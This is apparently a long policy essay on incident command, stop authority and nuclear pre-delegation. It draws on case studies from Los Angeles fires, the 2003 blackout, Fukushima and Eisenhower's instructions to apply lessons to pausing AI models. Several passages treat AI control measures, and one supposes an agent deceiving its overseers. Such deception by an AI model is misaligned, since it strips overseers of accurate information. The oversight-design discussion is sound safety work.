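In January 2025 two wind-driven fires burned on opposite sides of Los Angeles. The Palisades fire killed 12 people and the Eaton fire killed 19. Los Angeles County hired McChrystal Group, a consulting firm, to review its warnings and evacuations. The consultants reported in September 2025 that there was no single point of failure. Fire commanders, the sheriff's department and the county's emergency management office all had a part in evacuations, and the written policies on their responsibilities were outdated and unclear.

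The Eaton fire started soon after 6 p.m. on 7 January. According to the consultants, fire staff in the field suggested around midnight that unified command order evacuations farther west along the foothills. The order for western Altadena, where all but one of the fire's victims died, went out at about 3:25 a.m. Members of unified command told the consultants they did not remember the suggestion.

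A sole commander might have missed it too, since the wind had grounded aircraft, several fires were burning and information was poor. But when several offices must act on a suggestion, it can go unanswered without any of them noticing. The county could have used a default rule, such as sending a warning to the threatened area unless somebody in unified command objected within ten minutes.

### What researchers have found

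Academic studies of incident command are less exposed to institutional pressure than official reviews, although they are few and mostly qualitative.

Gregory Bigley and Karlene Roberts, in *The Incident Command System* (2001), studied how a formal hierarchy in a large fire department could cope with fast-changing emergencies. They found that the hierarchy was much more flexible than its organisation chart suggested. Firefighters built up the structure as an incident grew, switched people between roles, and replaced arrangements that failed. Authority also moved to people with relevant expertise, who could make decisions without having the highest rank, while the formal chain of command stayed in place. At a chemical fire, for instance, a junior specialist might in effect decide how close the crews could go.

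Bigley and Roberts also found that the department let its members improvise within limits, and that members worked to maintain a shared understanding of the incident. These findings favour incident command, but they come from one organisation whose members had the same training and faced fires regularly, so they can't show that the system would work among strangers.

Dick Buck, Joseph Trainor and Benigno Aguirre tested that wider claim in *A Critical Evaluation of the Incident Command System and NIMS* (2006) by examining the work of federal urban search and rescue teams in nine disasters. Incident command worked best when its users belonged to an existing community of responders, the tasks were routine for them, and few new groups or improvised arrangements emerged. In large disasters, volunteers arrive and local organisations take on unfamiliar jobs, and many of them have never heard of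 the system. Buck and colleagues therefore called it a partial solution and argued against making it the organising principle for every disaster.

Donald Moynihan's *The Network Governance of Crisis Response* (2009) compared several American emergencies, including the Pentagon attack and Katrina. In each, a temporary hierarchy was imposed on a network of agencies that kept their own powers and interests. Moynihan found that the network affected how the hierarchy worked. More members made coordination harder, agencies shared or contested authority regardless of the formal chart, and trust helped them work together where formal control could not. At the Pentagon, for example, Schwartz had command of the incident but could not make the neighbouring District of Columbia fire department accept it.

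Jessica Jensen and William Waugh's review, *The United States' Experience with the Incident Command System* (2014), found little empirical research behind a system that the federal government had promoted nationwide for a decade. None of these studies compared similar incidents with and without a designated commander, so they don't show how much designating one contributes.

### Conditions for success

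The evidence is strongest for shared training. Latham and Carwile credited it in Mississippi, federal officials blamed its absence in Louisiana, and Bigley and Roberts found it in a department where the system worked. Training matters partly because it lets people understand short orders. A commander who says "withdraw" does not have time to explain who is speaking, by what authority and where everyone should go.

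Prior trust matters most between organisations, where nobody can simply give an order. Combs and the Washington fire departments had that trust before the attack, but police officers in the North Tower and some of the firefighters they passed on the stairs did not. A practical way to build trust is to send liaison officers to work in one another's command posts. Since the Manchester bombing, the fire service there has placed a liaison officer with the police duty officer, according to *Statement from Chief Fire Officer Dave Russel on the Manchester Arena Inquiry*.

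Buck and colleagues found that incident command suits familiar work, by which they meant work where responders agree on their tasks. Firefighters, for example, rarely disagree about what a fire crew is for. At the Superdome after Hurricane Katrina, by contrast, the National Guard and the police each thought they were there to support the other.

The cases also show that an incident commander needs other people ready to share the work or take over, a need the studies stress less. Sexton needed somebody to take tasks away from him, and at Uvalde, somebody needed to step in for Arredondo. The industrial template for cyber incidents names primary, secondary and tertiary commanders, which covers a commander who is absent but not one who is overloaded or hesitates.

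An AI developer could meet most of these conditions among its own security staff, who can train together and rehearse the same few actions. The separate organisations that a wider shutdown depends on would find this much harder, because their staff may first meet during the incident. The work would also be unfamiliar to all of them, and Buck and colleagues found incident command weakest in that situation. Joint exercises would help with both problems, but only if the people who would take the calls attend.

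### How far to trust after-action reports

Official reviews mostly cover failures. A small fire that six firefighters put out in an afternoon doesn't lead to a public inquiry, although the officer on the first engine used the same system. The five cases therefore show ways a named commander can fail, but not how often. If the system works in thousands of ordinary incidents, readers of the famous reports will underestimate it. They might also overestimate how well it handles catastrophes, since most of its successes are in small incidents.

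Reviewers also know the outcome when they judge a decision. None of the fire chiefs at the World Trade Center command post is known to have believed that a whole tower could collapse, so keeping crews inside looks far more reckless now than it did then. Good inquiries correct for this. Saunders, for example, accepted that Sexton was right to declare Operation Plato even though the reports of gunfire turned out to be wrong.

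A more serious problem is who writes the reports. The White House's 228-page review of its own response to Katrina did not assess blame and included a 20-page section called "What Went Right", according to WUTC's *White House Report* (2006). Eight days earlier, the House committee had published a 520-page report listing hundreds of mistakes. Harry Reid, the Senate Democratic leader, called the White House version understated and often self-congratulatory, The Washington Times (2006) reported. Reid was a political opponent, but the House committee was also much harsher than the White House, even though its members came almost entirely from the president's party.

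Outside investigators depend on what the organisation will hand over, and Lieberman, Levin and colleagues complained in *Additional Views* that the administration had not cooperated with the Senate's investigation. Even so, Congress's auditors found "multiple chains of command", as PBS (2006) reported, and the House and Senate inquiries reached substantially the same conclusion. Because the inquiries had different sponsors, their agreement makes the finding more credible than any one report could.

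Arlington County's review falls somewhere in between. A contractor wrote it with a federal grant, after interviewing about 475 participants and holding 92 debriefing sessions. But the county commissioned it, senior representatives of the main participating organisations validated the draft, and some passages read like a tribute to the county's own fire chiefs. In discussing command, it criticises the District of Columbia's department more openly than any other. It also admits many practical shortcomings in the county's own response, including poor radios, limited supplies and the lack of a mobile command vehicle, and these admissions are easier to believe than the praise.

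The Los Angeles Fire Department's report on the Palisades fire, published in October 2025, is a much clearer case of a review being weakened before publication. In December, the Los Angeles Times compared the published version with earlier drafts. One draft stated that the decision not to fully staff up and deploy all available crews before the dangerous winds did not align with department policy. The final version stated that the deployment had gone "above and beyond" the department's standard. A section about failures was given the milder title "primary challenges". Kenneth Cook, the battalion chief who wrote the report, declined to endorse the final version.

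In January 2026, Jaime Moore, who had become fire chief after publication, confirmed that edits to several drafts had softened the language and reduced criticism of the department's leaders, so the newspaper's central claim is well established. The episode is a reason to be cautious about AI companies' accounts of their own incidents, such as OpenAI's report on the Hugging Face compromise.

Independent review takes time. Lord Kerslake's review of the Manchester response appeared within a year of the bombing and praised the duty officer's judgement in letting responders stay with the casualties. The statutory inquiry published its volume on the emergency response more than five years after the attack and was far more critical of how command had worked. Anyone who revised a plan after the first review would have missed much of what the second found. AI systems change within months, so a five-year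 inquiry would describe technology that nobody still used. An AI incident would therefore need a quick factual account first and an independent one soon after.

Reviewers can also identify a problem correctly without getting it fixed. Amy Donahue and Robert Tuohy found in *Lessons We Don't Learn* (2006) that responders identified the same problems, including unclear command and poor communications, in disaster after disaster. The inspectors who warned Greater Manchester Police and the officials who ran the April 2005 exercise had both found the weakness before it caused harm. Long lists of recommendations may be part of the problem. Arlington's review made 235 recommendations and drew lessons but ranked none of them, leaving the officials who controlled the budgets to set priorities.

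## Authority to stop a dangerous process without asking first

Stop authority is standing permission for a person on the spot to halt a dangerous process without asking first. The safety officer on an incident commander's staff has a form of it. That officer can order a crew off a weak roof but cannot choose where the crew goes next, because directing people is the commander's job. An organisation can give stop authority to hundreds of people at once because each of them may only halt one process. If they could all give one another orders, they would cause the confusion that incident command exists to prevent.

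Since 2013, American offshore oil rules have also separated the authority to stop work from the authority to restart it. Anyone on a rig may stop work that poses an imminent danger, without fear of reprisal. Only the person with "ultimate work authority", whom the company must identify in advance, may decide that the work can restart.

Some processes can't be made safe just by switching them off. A reactor needs cooling after it shuts down, an aircraft cannot stop in mid-air, and saving an overloaded power network may mean cutting off some customers. Authority to stop such a process has to cover whatever actions bring it to a safe state, even if they cause losses or are normally forbidden.

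### Reactor operators and the licence

American industry standards have long let the operator at a reactor's controls shut it down if its safety is in jeopardy. The decision is harder when protecting the public means violating the plant's licence. A licence includes technical specifications, which are detailed limits and procedures, and until 1983 federal rules allowed no departures from them, even in an emergency.

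*Staff Requirements* (Chilk, 1982), a memorandum from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's secretary with the proposed new rule attached, gives an example from the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. Operators needed to isolate the accumulators, tanks of emergency cooling water, to keep nitrogen out of the core while the reactor was still under substantial pressure. The technical specifications prohibited this because nobody had foreseen the need. A routine equipment test could also do harm if it came due during an emergency and distracted the crew.

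The rule that followed, 10 CFR 50.54(x), lets a plant take reasonable action that departs from its licence in an emergency if the action is immediately needed to protect public health and safety and no adequate action within the licence is "immediately apparent". A lawful alternative that somebody finds the next day should therefore not count against a decision made in minutes. Under 50.54(y), at least a licensed senior operator must approve the action beforehand. Victor Gilinsky, a member of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, had argued for a senior operator because he understood that ordinary operators were not trained in the reasons behind the technical specifications.

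The commission chose not to require its own staff's consent. Such an emergency would by definition leave no time to amend the licence, and asking for consent would shift responsibility for safety from the plant to the regulator. The commission's people on site might also not be qualified to judge the action. Under the proposal, plant staff would telephone the commission before acting if time allowed, and as soon as possible afterwards if not. The commission would then review the decision and take enforcement action only if plant staff had acted unreasonably in the circumstances. It admitted that the proposal gave plants little guidance on recognising such an emergency.

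An operator can use the emergency exception only to respond to danger, not just to keep the plant earning money. If following the licence would force a shutdown with no safety benefit, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission decides through a separate process whether to waive enforcement.

*Clarified Requirements When Licensees Depart From a License Condition or Technical Specification* (2008), draft guidance from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, explained that the decision passes from the senior operator to more senior company staff if they are available. These staff need neither an operator's licence nor the senior operator's agreement. An industry template had required the operator and the senior staff to agree, which the commission considered acceptable but unnecessary. The commission's reading preserves the chain of command, but a manager who knows less about the reactor could overrule the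 senior operator, who Gilinsky thought should decide.

In a newer set of rules, the Code of Federal Regulations' *Facility licensee requirements* repeats the emergency exception for newer kinds of plant and adds "generally licensed reactor operators" to those who can approve a departure. These operators work at plants whose designs do not rely on operators to limit an accident. Under the same code's *Generally licensed reactor operators*, anyone whose job may involve handling the controls of such a plant has this licence automatically, subject to certain restrictions.

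### Grid operators and the blackout of 2003

Grid operators may cut off some customers to keep the rest of the network running, a practice called load shedding. Operators at FirstEnergy, an Ohio utility, had written procedures for load shedding but did not use them on 14 August 2003. The blackout that followed affected about 50 million people in the United States and Canada. It cost the United States between $4 billion and $10 billion, according to the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Final Report on the Implementation of the Task Force Recommendations* (2006).

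The timeline below comes from the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *August 14th Blackout*, the main investigation.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 14:14 | The control room's alarm software fails, and the operators do not realise it |
| 14:32 | A neighbouring utility calls about a fault on a shared line, but FirstEnergy's operators see no sign of it |
| 15:05 to 15:41 | Three major lines fail after touching overgrown trees |
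| 15:42 | An operator tells the computer staff that something is "seriously sick" |
| 15:45 | The shift supervisor tells a manager that they seem to be losing the system |
| 16:05 | A fourth major line fails, and the blackout begins to cascade across the region |

The task force calculated that cutting 1,500 megawatts of demand around Cleveland and Akron before the fourth line failed could have averted the wider blackout. That is about 2.4 percent of the 61,800 megawatts eventually lost. A FirstEnergy spokesman replied that blacking out Cleveland "may or may not" have worked, according to The Week's *Blackout was avoidable*. The calculation depends on a computer model, but NERC, the industry's reliability council, reached a similar conclusion in *August 14, 2003, Blackout* (2004). It found a high probability that automatic load shedding in the Cleveland-Akron area would have confined the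 outage there.

For most of the afternoon the operators did not know they had an emergency. They relied on their experience of ordinary days and had no simulator training for a major disturbance. Even after 15:45, nobody at FirstEnergy formally declared an emergency. Shedding load would also have been slow, because the company could switch off few customers remotely. Its plan was designed for rotating cuts during energy shortages and involved calling staff out to operate switches. The regional coordinator might have stepped in, but it lacked clear authority and a full view of FirstEnergy's network.

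NERC then required FirstEnergy to be able to shed 1,500 megawatts within ten minutes of an order from either its own operator or the regional coordinator. About 20 minutes had passed between the supervisor's warning and the failure of the fourth line, so in theory this would have been fast enough. But it would have been too slow for the cascade that followed, most of which took place in its last 12 seconds. NERC concluded that operators can't always be expected to analyse and correct such a failure within minutes, so it asked regional bodies to study automatic load shedding.

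Baltimore's grid operators did use the authority in a later emergency. They shed about 20 megawatts, cutting off 4,000 customers, when engineering studies showed that a cascading failure could affect the whole city. ReliabilityFirst, a regional reliability organisation, estimated that this prevented a possible uncontrolled loss of more than 1,500 megawatts. The customers who were cut off could not see the blackout they had been spared, which is a common difficulty for anyone who stops a process in time.

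### Grounding air traffic on 11 September 2001

At 9:42 a.m. on 11 September 2001, the Federal Aviation Administration's command centre in Virginia learned from news reports that an aircraft had hit the Pentagon. Ben Sliney, the centre's national operations manager, then ordered all the agency's facilities to tell every aircraft to land at the nearest airport. Nobody had given such an order before, but about 4,500 aircraft soon landed without incident, according to *The 9/11 Commission Report*.

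Sliney did not head the FAA. The 9/11 Commission's *Staff Statement 17* explains that the command centre oversaw daily traffic, while FAA headquarters in Washington was ultimately responsible for managing the airspace. Sliney gave his order without waiting for one from Norman Mineta, the transportation secretary, who later testified that he had also told the FAA to bring the planes down.

The order affected far more than a single machine, but it did not put Sliney in command of the national response. For instance, it gave him no authority over fighter jets or the rescue work in New York. Controllers had never diverted every aircraft at once, but each of them already knew how to divert one.

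Sliney told the 9/11 Commission (2004) that he would have shut down far more traffic, and much sooner, if someone had suggested that a hijacker could fly the aircraft. Controllers were used to hijackers who forced the pilots to fly. Sliney was evidently willing to act, but he learned too late what kind of danger he faced.

### Divided command on the Deepwater Horizon

BP leased the drilling rig Deepwater Horizon from its owner, Transocean. On 20 April 2010, oil and gas burst from the well below the rig in the Gulf of Mexico, and the explosions and fire killed 11 people. The rig's emergency disconnect system was supposed to seal the well and detach the rig so that it could move away.

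The offshore installation manager was in charge of the rig while it was connected to a well, and the captain was in charge when it was moving or in an emergency. The Coast Guard's 2011 investigation found that authority did not pass promptly to the captain when the explosions began. The captain asked the installation manager for permission to disconnect, although he should already have been in charge. There was a rule for transferring command but no clear signal that the transfer had happened.

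Chris Pleasant, the subsea supervisor, went to the bridge and announced that he was activating the disconnect. The captain told him to calm down and said they were not disconnecting, but Pleasant pressed the button anyway. The disconnect failed, probably because the explosions had already damaged the connections to the equipment on the seabed, so clearer authority on the bridge might have made little difference by then.

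The crew had a better opportunity to act earlier, before the blowout. BP and Transocean already allowed any worker to stop a job that seemed unsafe, and a pressure test gave readings that should have warned the crew that the well was not sealed. But the people in charge accepted a mistaken explanation for the readings, so they saw no reason to stop and carried on. Federal investigators later concluded that the crew's failure to stop work after several warnings had contributed to the disaster.

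### Three levels of authority at Fukushima

A tsunami cut off power to the cooling systems at Japan's Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant on 11 March 2011. The operating reactors had shut down automatically after the earthquake, but their fuel still produced heat. The next day, fresh water for reactor 1 ran short, and just after 7 p.m. the site superintendent, Masao Yoshida, began pumping in seawater, which would ruin the reactor.

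About 20 minutes later, Yoshida got a call from Ichiro Takekuro, an executive of the plant's owner, Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), and its representative at the prime minister's office. Takekuro told him to stop because Prime Minister Naoto Kan had not yet approved the pumping. Kan had been asking whether seawater might restart the nuclear chain reaction. TEPCO's head office also wanted Yoshida to wait. Yoshida privately told a subordinate to ignore the order he was about to give. He then ordered a stop over the video link to Tokyo, but the pumping continued.

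TEPCO announced in May that it had interrupted the pumping for 55 minutes, but corrected this a few days later when Yoshida revealed that he had kept it going. It reprimanded him verbally. Yoshida was right to keep cooling the reactor, although TEPCO later found that some of the water had leaked into other pipes before reaching it. But because he could not openly refuse the order, people in Tokyo were making decisions based on false information about the reactor.

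In 2012 the Japanese parliament's investigation criticised the prime minister's office for intervening directly in the work at the site. Kan had reasons to distrust the company, which had been slow to release pressure from reactor 1 and had explained the delay poorly. The American rule on departing from a licence would have let the plant act without the government's consent, but under the commission's 2008 reading, an available superior in the company could still have taken the decision away from Yoshida.

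### Stock-market circuit breakers

Stock exchanges stop trading automatically when prices fall by a set percentage, so nobody has to decide whether the fall is justified, and no official risks being fired for stopping the market too early. In the United States, trading in all shares halts for 15 minutes if the S&P 500, an index of large companies, falls 7 percent below the previous day's close, and again if the fall reaches 13 percent. These two halts don't apply in the last 35 minutes of a normal trading day. A fall of 20 percent ends trading for the day whenever it happens. The 7 percent halt took effect four times in March 2020 as the coronavirus spread.

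A fixed number works well here because everyone can measure the index, and a false stop usually halts trading for only 15 minutes. But people have to choose the number, and they can choose badly. In January 2016, China introduced a circuit breaker that paused trading after a 5 percent fall and ended it for the day after 7 percent. It closed the market on two of its first four days, the second time less than half an hour after opening. Critics argued that investors had rushed to sell before the next halt. The regulator concluded that the system was doing more harm than good and suspended it that week.

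The threshold for stopping a process can also be set too high. In the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, American share prices plunged and mostly recovered within about half an hour, but they never fell far enough to trigger a market-wide halt. A separate mechanism at a Chicago futures exchange paused trading in one important contract for five seconds, faster than any committee could have agreed to do it, and prices steadied soon after trading resumed.

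An AI developer could set similar numerical limits, for example by pausing any agent that creates more than a certain number of credentials in an hour. Whether an agent is deceiving its overseers would be much harder to judge by a number. The developer needs a person to make that judgement, or at least a default rule for when nobody does, such as OpenAI's 30-minute limit.

### Why people use the authority or hold back

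Fear of punishment does not explain the delay in most of these emergencies. FirstEnergy's operators did not know what was happening, and the Deepwater Horizon's crew misunderstood what they saw. A promise of legal protection would not have helped either group, but better instruments might have, as might triggers based on something a person can observe. "Stop if two tests disagree and nobody can explain why within ten minutes" is easier to apply than "stop if the well is unsafe".

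The US-Canada task force nevertheless worried that fear of blame might deter operators from shedding load. It recommended that legislators and regulators protect operators, both organisations and individuals, from lawsuits if they shed load under approved guidelines, and that officials state publicly that doing so was not a sign of operator failure. The concern is sensible, because an operator who cuts power to a hospital's neighbourhood causes a visible harm to prevent an uncertain one. But the investigators did not find that fear of a lawsuit had stopped anyone from shedding load on 14 August.

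The protection that followed was patchy. By 2006 some American state regulators had said informally that operators were adequately protected, and the federal regulator had agreed to consider limits on liability case by case. Canadian authorities reported that their existing laws were sufficient. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force asked for no further action but warned that retaliation could still be a powerful disincentive to shedding load in time. For example, an employer could pass over a cautious operator for promotion even if the law protected that operator from lawsuits.

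Protection also depends on whether the emergency was foreseen. The task force's rule protects people who follow approved guidelines, and they know this in advance, but it does little for someone facing a danger the guidelines omit. The nuclear rule covers unforeseen dangers, but the operator has to wait for a review to learn whether the regulator considers the action reasonable. An AI company could guarantee protection to engineers who pause a model when a listed alarm sounds, and judge any other pause by whether it was reasonable. Someone other than the engineer's manager should make that judgment, because the pause may have lost the manager a customer.

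Rehearsal makes stopping a process less risky for the person who does it. After the blackout, NERC required at least five days a year of emergency training and drills for everyone responsible for running the grid in real time. Toyota goes further by making stops part of ordinary work. A worker who notices a problem pulls a cord to call a team leader, and the line stops if they can't fix it before the car reaches the end of that work station. People who do this every week have much less reason to doubt that the company means what it says. Frequent use also shows managers how often stops are unnecessary, which they can't learn from an emergency button that nobody uses.

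Whoever holds the authority must also know that the decision is theirs. Thomas Kean, who chaired the 9/11 Commission, said in June 2004 that a recent aviation incident had given him "the jitters" because nobody was quite sure who should give the order. This was almost three years after Sliney's order, and officials had told the commission that such problems were fixed. An AI company can check by phoning the engineer on duty at 3 a.m. and asking which models they may stop without calling anyone.

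## How nuclear forces delegate authority in advance

Unlike grid operators and reactor crews, who need authority to stop something, a nuclear commander may need authority to use weapons, which nobody can undo. The political scientist Peter Feaver called the resulting difficulty the always/never problem. As Narang (2020) summarises it, states need their nuclear weapons to always be usable when they want them and never be used otherwise.

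A coded lock on a bomb shows the conflict between keeping nuclear weapons usable when they are needed and preventing their unauthorized use. The lock prevents a rogue crew from arming the bomb, but it also stops a loyal crew if everyone who knew the code is dead. Giving the crew the code in advance solves that problem but allows a rogue crew to arm the bomb. Feaver and Geers add a third aim in *When the Urgency of Time and Circumstances Clearly Does Not Permit*: civilian leaders should control nuclear weapons far more tightly than ordinary ones. Pre-delegation helps keep the weapons usable, but it somewhat weakens both civilian control and the protection against unauthorized use.

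### Why Eisenhower gave some of the authority away

American presidents at first kept the decision to use nuclear weapons to themselves. On 10 August 1945, the day after the bombing of Nagasaki, General George Marshall wrote on a memo that the next bomb was not to be released over Japan without the president's express authority. In 1948, President Truman told his defence secretary that he did not want "some dashing lieutenant colonel" deciding when to drop one. Bombs had no locks then, so anyone who held one could set it off, and Truman kept them in civilian hands. According to Knight-Boyle's *All the King's Weapons* (2025), he wanted to prevent unnecessary use.

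By the mid-1950s the Soviet Union had hydrogen bombs, and the United States had very little early warning and no efficient way to send the president's nuclear orders to the forces. A surprise attack on Washington could have killed the president and left commanders with intact weapons but no lawful orders. In February 1956 Eisenhower asked his National Security Council whether a commander whose radar showed enemy bombers about to attack would not use every weapon available.

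One alternative to pre-delegation is to rely on the legal line of presidential succession, which runs from the vice president to the Speaker of the House and so on. But Feaver and Geers doubt that more than a handful of these successors would be ready to manage a nuclear war, and an attack might kill many of them at once. Command could also pass down through the military, but then several people might each believe they were acting as president whenever communications failed and came back. Communications that could survive every possible attack would be prohibitively expensive. Pre-delegation costs almost nothing and leaves the legal authority with the president, who can take back control once communications are restored.

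Another answer was to launch missiles as soon as sensors showed an incoming attack, while the president was still alive to order it. Launching on warning keeps the decision with the president but leaves only minutes to make it. William Odom, a White House aide, objected in 1979 because he thought the warning systems were not good enough, according to the National Security Archive (2019), a George Washington University research group that gets secret documents declassified.

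### The instructions of 1957 and 1959

Eisenhower delegated the authority in stages. In April 1956 he let air defence forces use nuclear weapons, under specified conditions, against aircraft attacking the United States. In May 1957 he approved a broader authorisation covering attacks by sea, attacks on American forces abroad, and retaliation after a nuclear attack on the United States. It could not take effect until officials had written detailed instructions and he had approved them, which took until late 1959.

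The 1957 authorisation could extend down to the commanders of field armies, fleets and air forces, but no lower. Eisenhower wanted a much smaller group to hold the authority. In December 1958 he insisted that senior commanders not pass it on, for example to the head of the Seventh Army in Europe, without his specific approval. The commanders who received it included the heads of Strategic Air Command, which controlled the long-range bombers, and of the European and Atlantic commands.

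Commanders' freedom to use nuclear weapons depended on what was under attack and where the weapons would explode. McGeorge Bundy, the national security adviser, summarised the rules for President Johnson in 1964, when they were essentially the same as Eisenhower's. The National Security Archive has published the summary.

| Situation | What a commander could do | Duty to ask first |
|---|---|---|
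| Bombers or submarines about to attack the United States | Use nuclear weapons against them in the upper atmosphere or on the high seas | None |
| A major attack on American forces abroad | Use nuclear weapons against the attacking forces, but not automatically against Soviet territory | "Make every effort" to consult the president, so far as this was consistent with preserving the command |
| A nuclear attack on the United States | Order an attack on Soviet territory (Strategic Air Command) | The same duty; the commander could act alone only if the president could not be reached |

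Eisenhower reasoned that using a nuclear weapon against a bomber far from any city was "a very much less serious matter" than using one on a country. He therefore required the least consultation for the least destructive use.

The Office of the Historian's *Memorandum From JCS to Commander in Chief, SAC* sets further limits. A commander may act only when urgency "clearly" rules out a decision by the president or a successor, and only until one of them can be reached. Each commander must make sure that nobody assumes the authority "through accident or misinformation". Before any retaliation, staff must also confirm, by procedures the president has approved, that a nuclear attack has occurred. The companion instructions, in the Office of the Historian's *Memorandum From JCS to Commander in Chief, Atlantic*, tell the commander to warn bomber crews that they may be recalled before they reach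 their targets. Launching bombers, unlike launching missiles, was one of the few steps in a nuclear war that anybody could reverse.

At a meeting in June 1958, Eisenhower objected that delegating to a "local commander would be getting pretty far out", although he accepted that a fast war might require it. He later wrote parts of the instructions himself and told Thomas Gates, the deputy defence secretary, to brief the commanders in person so that they all understood the letter and the spirit the same way.

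His staff found problems that he might have missed. James Lay, the National Security Council's executive secretary, reviewed a draft in 1958 (Lay, in *Memorandum From Lay to Gray*). The draft defined an attack as a major assault that posed an immediate and vital threat, but its example was one submarine trying to enter a major American port underwater. It let commanders assume that an unidentified attacker was Soviet, Chinese or from one of their allies, and Lay asked what would happen if the submarine belonged to a Middle Eastern country. It also let them strike attacking forces inside Soviet territory. Lay pointed out that with long-range weapons, such "defence" might be the same as retaliation.

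The instructions still carried one large risk because, apart from a reference to missiles, they did not distinguish between nuclear and conventional attacks on American forces abroad. If Soviet tanks had overrun those forces in West Germany, the European commander could have started a nuclear war. Burr (2001), in *First Declassification of Eisenhower's Instructions to Commanders Predelegating Nuclear Weapons Use, 1959-1960*, explains that Eisenhower had reservations but accepted this risk. He believed that Soviet leaders would not choose their own destruction, and he trusted his commanders.

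That trust may have been excessive. In 1957 General Curtis LeMay, then head of Strategic Air Command, told a presidential commission that he would destroy Soviet aircraft before they took off if he saw them massing for an attack. Nothing in the declassified instructions allowed a commander to strike first.

### What Kennedy and Johnson kept

Ten days after Kennedy took office, Bundy warned him that a commander who faced a substantial Russian military action and could not reach the president could "start the thermonuclear holocaust on his own initiative". Kennedy did not change the instructions, so they were in force during the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962. In January 1963 Robert McNamara, the defence secretary, told other officials that pre-delegation was "not in the US interest", because a commander might mistake an accidental launch or explosion for an all-out attack. But in March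 1964 he recommended that Johnson approve an updated version, according to the National Security Archive's *First Documented Evidence That U.S. Presidents Predelegated Nuclear Weapons Release Authority* (1998).

By then the instructions had a code name, Furtherance. Notes of Johnson's briefing in March 1964 show how casually officials could treat succession. If commanders could not reach the president, power would go to the vice president, or if there was none, to McNamara, the defence secretary. The vice presidency was vacant at the time because Johnson had become president after Kennedy's assassination, but by law the Speaker of the House was next in line.

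On 14 October 1968, Johnson's advisers told him that Furtherance needed to change. If the president died or disappeared during an attack on the United States, the standing instructions called for a full nuclear response against both the Soviet Union and China, even if only one of them had attacked, or if the attack was small, accidental or non-nuclear. Walt Rostow, the national security adviser, told Johnson, "This was dangerous." The Joint Chiefs of Staff agreed.

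Johnson approved the changes the next day. Commanders could now make a limited response, aimed at the country responsible, and would answer a conventional attack with conventional weapons. They also received two documents instead of one. The second summarized American agreements with other countries about nuclear weapons. The new instructions took effect only after officials had briefed every commander.

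Planners had recognised the problem with China years earlier. When the main nuclear war plan of 1960 combined Soviet and Chinese targets, General David Shoup, the head of the Marine Corps, protested that it was unfair to attack China if it had done nothing. The next version let the president hold back strikes on individual countries. Burr infers in *U.S. Had Plans for "Full Nuclear Response" In Event President Killed* (2012) that Furtherance had no such provision. If so, a commander following the president's instructions after an attack on Washington could not have spared China, even though a living president could have.

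The declassified papers do not explain why nobody corrected this sooner. Secrecy probably contributed. The officials who wrote top-secret studies of the command system's weaknesses were the most likely to notice the mismatch, but they were not free to discuss the instructions. Nobody ever carried out the orders, so routine use could not reveal the problem either.

Later presidents reduced the delegated authority, although the dates are uncertain. Feaver and Geers cite reports that the government planned to withdraw at least some of it in 1976, while research by Brookings Institution analyst Bruce Blair indicates that it lasted into the late 1980s. Knight-Boyle finds that the last formal authority, to use small nuclear weapons in North American air defence, appears to have ended in 1992. American submarine crews who lost contact with their commanders could still physically launch their missiles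 until 1997, when the navy finished fitting a device that prevented it. General Robert Kehler, who later headed the American nuclear forces, told Knight-Boyle that officials gradually concluded the risks outweighed the benefits. Better warning and communications also made pre-delegation less necessary.

### Soviet commanders in Cuba

The Soviet Union sent about 100 short-range nuclear weapons to Cuba in 1962, as well as the longer-range missiles that caused the crisis. Officers there probably could not fire the longer-range missiles without codes from Moscow, but they could fire the short-range weapons. On 8 September, officials in Moscow drafted an order that would have let the commander in Cuba, General Issa Pliyev, use the short-range weapons against an American invasion if he lost contact with Moscow. The defence minister, Rodion Malinovsky, never signed it.

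Accounts differ on whether Pliyev had the authority anyway. General Anatoly Gribkov, who helped plan the deployment, said in 1992 that Malinovsky had given it orally before the commanders left for Cuba. On 27 October, with an invasion apparently close, Malinovsky cabled Pliyev that he was categorically forbidden to use nuclear weapons without orders from Moscow. The National Security Archive (2013) takes this as indirect support for Gribkov, since Moscow evidently worried that officers thought they could act alone. But a cautious ministry might have sent the same cable even if the officers had never had permission. Either way, Moscow sent its commanders to Cuba without a signed rule that settled the question.

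Unknown to the US government, four Soviet submarines near Cuba each carried a nuclear torpedo. The National Security Archive (2012) reports that their captains had oral instructions to use it if the Americans attacked and holed the hull. The American navy planned to drop four or five harmless explosive charges as a signal to surface, and the State Department told the Soviet foreign ministry about this plan. The captains later said that the message never reached them. A crew that could not see the surface therefore had to judge whether the explosions were a signal or an attack that permitted a nuclear response.

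On the night of 27 October one submarine, B-59, surfaced among American ships and aircraft because its batteries were flat. Its captain, Valentin Savitsky, climbed to the conning tower, where searchlights blinded him and aircraft fired cannon close by. According to Ryurik Ketov, who commanded another of the submarines, Savitsky thought war had begun. He ordered an urgent dive and called for the nuclear torpedo, but a signalling officer and his equipment were blocking the stairway down. Vasily Arkhipov, the brigade's chief of staff, was still on the tower and saw that the Americans were signalling. He called Savitsky back and calmed him, and nobody passed the order to the torpedo officer.

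Vadim Orlov, who headed the radio intercept team on B-59, remembered it differently. In his account in Mozgovoi (2002), *The Cuban Samba of the Quartet of Foxtrots*, the submarine was still underwater when Savitsky raged about sinking the Americans, then consulted Arkhipov and the deputy political officer and decided to surface. Ketov and Orlov were not on the tower. Arkhipov was, but he avoided discussing the torpedo or his own part in his only known public talk about the incident, in 1997, according to the National Security Archive (2022). The claim that Savitsky came close to using the torpedo is fairly well supported, but the details are not.

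Neither version describes a formal vote among the officers. Arkhipov seems to have helped because he was present, was senior enough for Savitsky to listen to him, and, in Ketov's account, had a better view. A rule requiring a second signature would not have ensured any of this.

### Perimeter, letters of last resort and sole authority

In the 1980s, the Soviet Union deployed Perimeter, also known as Dead Hand, a partly automatic system for retaliating against a first strike. As David Hoffman describes it in *The Dead Hand* (2009), leaders would activate the system in a crisis. If sensors then detected nuclear explosions and the links to the leadership had failed, a few duty officers in a deep bunker could launch rockets that would transmit firing orders to the missiles. Soviet officials had considered a fully automatic version but rejected it.

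Perimeter's supporters argued that it made a hasty launch less likely, because a leader who knew that retaliation would follow in any case could wait to see whether a warning was real. The argument is reasonable, but the system also treated silence from the leadership as evidence that the leadership had been destroyed. The bunker officers were the last check on that inference, and they would have had very little information of their own.

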